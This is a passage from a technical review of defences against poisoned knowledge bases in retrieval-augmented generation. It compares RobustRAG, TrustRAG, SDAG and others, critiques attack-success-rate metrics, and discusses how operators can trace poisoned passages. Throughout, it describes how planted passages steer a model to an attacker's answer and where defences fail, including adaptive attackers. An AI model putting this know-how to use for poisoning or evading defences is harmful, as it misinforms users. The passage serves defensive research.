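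Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the Willoughby question, one of them poisoned. If the four clean passages all name Greg Wise, that answer wins by four votes to one. If three passages are poisoned to name Hugh Grant, his name wins by three to two. A poisoned passage can't gain extra votes through its wording. For example, CorruptRAG's trick of calling other sources outdated doesn't affect their votes, because that warning isn't in the model's input when it processes the clean passages.

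RobustRAG also provides a certificate for individual questions, which is a mathematical guarantee that the quality of the answer can't fall below a certain level if at most a given number of the retrieved passages are poisoned. The guarantee holds whatever those passages contain, so it covers even attackers who know exactly how the defence works.

The voting version shows when such a guarantee is possible. Suppose that without an attack, $h$ passages vote for the correct answer and $r$ vote for the most popular wrong one. The attacker gets $p$ texts into the top $k$, which pushes out $p$ honest passages. In the worst case, all the displaced passages had voted correctly and all the new ones vote for that wrong answer. The correct answer is still certain to win if

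$$h - p > r + p, \quad\text{or}\quad h > r + 2p$$

With five correct votes and none against, the guarantee covers up to two poisoned texts. With only two correct votes, it covers none, because there must be more than twice as many correct votes as poisoned texts. This is common, since the top five passages often include only one or two that support the correct answer. Without a guarantee, the correct answer may still win, but a well-placed poisoned text could tie or beat it.

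RobustRAG's keyword version collects words that recur across the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from them. Its certificate is harder to calculate but weakens for the same reason. No version can guarantee robustness against Zou and colleagues' standard attack, which fills all of the top five retrieved passages.

Jiao and colleagues gave every defence ten passages, and the share of poisoned passages mattered much as the voting example predicts. With Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA, RobustRAG reduced the ASR from 74% to 33% with three poisoned texts, but only from 77% to 62% with five. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG made no consistent difference, even against three.

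Dahal and Xiong had less success with an adapted keyword version. On HotpotQA with one poisoned text per question, 60 of 100 answers contained the attacker's answer with or without the defence. Only 21 of the 100 sets of passages still held all the evidence needed, and 22 held none. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, so a model that reads each passage separately may not find the answer in any of them.

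The loss of accuracy on clean questions varies widely. Gao and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced accuracy on Natural Questions from 77% to 62% with Qwen2.5-7B, but from 76% to 17% with Mistral-7B. It also took 8–48 seconds per question, compared with 3–8 for BiRD. The differences between models may partly reflect how the researchers ran the defence. Dahal and Xiong's code at first saved only the first line of each final answer, which made RobustRAG look very effective. When they used the full answers, the number of answers containing the attacker's answer rose from 23 to 60 with one poisoned text, and from 26 to 91 with five.

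### Asking the model what it already knows

TrustRAG first uses clustering to filter out suspicious passages. The model then compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge, which the attacker can't edit, and resolves any conflict. If the model learned in training that Greg Wise played the role, it can reject the Hugh Grant passage even if no other passage contradicts it.

Dahal and Xiong had another language model judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. With Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, an adapted version of TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11 per 100 questions with one poisoned text, and from 77 to 9 with five. On Natural Questions, endorsements fell from 42 to 7 with one poisoned text and from 59 to 2 with five. The attack was the standard one by Zou and colleagues, so the attacker did not try to evade TrustRAG.

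Questions based on Wikipedia favour TrustRAG because the model probably knows many of the answers already. For a question about a company's current refund policy, TrustRAG would have to rely on its clustering step, which is of little use against a single poisoned text. If the facts have changed recently, the model's memory may be out of date and lead it to reject a correct passage.

Telling the model to be careful is not a reliable defence. When Dahal and Xiong instructed a model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsements with one poisoned text rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. They don't establish why. Prompting did work for Zhurekbay and colleagues, who told GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, to compare the passages with its own knowledge, so the result may depend on the model and on how specific the instruction is.

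### Text that works through its neighbours

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to take in information from earlier tokens as it processes each new one. When a prompt contains several passages in a row, the model's internal representation of the later ones therefore depends on those before them. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, argue that this allows harmful interactions between poisoned and honest passages. Their defence, SDAG, blocks attention between passages. It lets the token at position $r$ use the token at position $c$ only if $A_{r,c} = 1$:

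$$A_{r,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le r \text{ and } (c \in B_T \text{ or } r \in B_C \text{ or } r,c \in B_i \text{ for some } i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$B_T$ is the task instructions, $B_i$ is passage $i$, and $B_C$ is the question and any other context. Each passage can use the instructions and its own earlier words but nothing from other passages. The question and the answer can still use everything, so the model can combine facts from several passages, which is difficult with RobustRAG.

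Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on Llama-8B with one poisoned text among five passages. It reduced the ASR from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions. With the larger Llama-70B, the ASR on Natural Questions fell from 39% to 18%. With two poisoned texts among the five, the ASR on HotpotQA fell only from 77% to 63%.

RAGDefender, a filter that looks for similar documents, showed the opposite pattern. On HotpotQA, it didn't help against one poisoned text, where the attack success rate was 70%, but it reduced the rate for two texts from 77% to 32%. Using both defences lowered the two-text rate to 28%, which suggests that methods relying on different assumptions can complement each other.

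Dekel and colleagues, who designed SDAG, may be wrong about why it works. In their main test with one poisoned text, they placed it after the honest passages, immediately before the question. Tokens can use only earlier tokens, so the poisoned text couldn't have affected how the model processed those passages. The benefit must have come from something else, such as preventing the poisoned text from drawing on the honest passages, or preventing the honest passages from interfering with each other. Dekel and colleagues got similar results with the poisoned text in other positions, where their explanation could apply.

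SDAG modestly reduces accuracy on clean questions. When Llama received only unpoisoned, relevant passages from HotpotQA, its accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with the blocked attention raised it to 92%, which Dekel and colleagues present as a full recovery. But those examples came from HotpotQA's training questions, and the ordinary model used for comparison had not been trained on them, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning the task.

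In tests, several attackers adapted their texts, but SDAG still did better than ordinary attention against all of them. One attacker chose the text whose embedding was closest to the honest passages, which raised the attack success rate under SDAG on Natural Questions from 17% to 23%. Others read the honest passages first, or revised a text after seeing SDAG's answer.

The defence requires control over the model's attention, so an operator who rents a commercial model through an API can't add it.

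### What a low attack success rate can hide

A system that refused every question would have an ASR of zero, and some defences are almost as unhelpful. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, prompt injections succeeded 13% of the time against an undefended Mistral-7B, which answered 72% of the MS-MARCO questions correctly. ReliabilityRAG, a defence that looks for a set of passages that don't contradict one another, reduced the ASR to 3%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers to 6%.

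An answer can also be wrong without being the one the attacker wanted. In an example from Dahal and Xiong, the question was which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand involves cattle worship. The correct answer was Sohrai and the attacker's was Pongal, but the system named Govatsa Dwadashi. This counts as a successful defence under the ASR, although the user is still misinformed.

To expose such cases, Dahal and Xiong record four answers to each question: with and without poisoned texts, and with and without the defence. For the poisoned questions, they calculate

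$$N = P - J$$

where $P$ is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, $J$ is the share on which it introduces that answer, and $N$ is the net benefit. They also check whether the defence makes the attacker's answer more common on clean questions.

On HotpotQA with one poisoned text, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, so $N$ was zero. Reporting only the 20 prevented attacks would make the defence look useful, while reporting only the totals (60 before and 60 after) would suggest that it did nothing.

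Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed answers, 20 counted as preventing the attacker's answer and 20 as introducing it. They found that 16 of the preventions were genuine, but only six of the introductions were. In the other 14, TrustRAG mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it, which automatic text matching can't distinguish from repeating it. Text matching therefore showed no improvement, whereas endorsements fell from 35 to 11 when a model judged the answers.

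The judge and human readers agreed in 64 of the 69 cases where both gave a clear yes or no on whether an answer endorsed the false claim, but the judge was often unsure. It couldn't decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, perhaps partly because TrustRAG gives long explanations, with a median of about 170 words. So there is good evidence that TrustRAG reduces endorsement of false claims, but its effect on answers to ordinary questions is unknown.

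In Edemacu and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, the attacker's answer appeared in 8–9% of the GPT models' responses and 31% of LLaMA-3's even when the knowledge base contained no poisoned text. FilterRAG's 9% ASR is therefore about as low as could be expected.

The next table puts the main defences side by side, but the set-ups differ too much to rank them.

| Defence and test | ASR without → with the defence | Accuracy on clean questions | Attacker who knew about the defence |
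|---|---|---|---|
| FilterRAG: HotpotQA, GPT-4o, two of four passages poisoned | 93% → 9% | Not measured | Not tested |
| GuardRAG: HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B, five poisoned texts | 77% → 6% | 90% with the defence | 77% → 23% |
| BiRD: Natural Questions, Mistral-7B, five poisoned texts | 93% → 6% | 77% → 62% | Not tested |
| RobustRAG: HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B, five poisoned texts | 77% → 62% | 77% → 62% (Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B) | Covered by the certificate, but only for a few poisoned passages |
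| TrustRAG: HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B, one poisoned text | 35% → 11% (endorsements) | Unclear | Not tested |
| SDAG: HotpotQA, Llama-8B, one poisoned text | 68% → 41% | 78% → 71% | Still better than ordinary attention |

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by testing 13 attacks and seven defences in a common framework. It concludes that current defences don't provide robust protection, but it predates GuardRAG, BiRD and SDAG. Dahal and Xiong also point out that it reports success and accuracy as overall rates, which don't show which answers a defence corrected and which it made wrong.

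### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a poisoned text gets past every defence, the operator can still find and remove it once someone reports the wrong answer. RAGForensics does this in rounds, retrieving texts related to the answer and asking a language model which of them look poisoned. RAGOrigin attributes the misleading answer to texts in the knowledge base. *Needle-in-RAG* also deals with tracing. If the attacker edited an existing document, deleting it would also remove its legitimate content, so the operator needs to find the altered passage and restore the earlier version.

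An operator can also remove passages from the prompt and ask the question again. Dahal and Xiong did this for Natural Questions with five poisoned texts. The attack had introduced the attacker's answer in 90 of 100 cases, and removing all the poisoned passages made it disappear in 87 of those 90. Removing only one text is often not enough, because in 91 of the 92 cases where the attacker's answer appeared under attack, at least one of the poisoned texts could produce it alone. An investigator who removes a different text may see no change.

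In the test, nothing replaced the removed passages. In a live system, the retriever fills the gap with the next-ranked passage, which could be another of the attacker's texts. The operator therefore has to repeat the question after each deletion, preferably in several wordings, until the false answer stops appearing.

This kind of test can also implicate a genuine passage. Dahal and Xiong tried to write poisoned texts that would work only in combination with a genuine passage. In 311 attempts with Llama-3-8B, the attacker's answer appeared 27 times. In seven of those cases it depended on both passages, so removing either one fixed the answer and the test couldn't show which was false. Citations are also an unreliable guide, since Guo found that the source an answer cites isn't always the one that most influenced it.

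Tracing works best if the operator has logged which passages the model received for each answer, because the knowledge base may have changed by the time someone complains. Once the operator has found the poisoned text, they also have to delete it from cached results, agents' notes and backups. They should also check what else the same contributor has submitted and which other questions retrieved the text.

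None of this starts until someone notices a problem. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the refund period has expired, the customer may keep the product without complaining, and the operator would have nothing to investigate.
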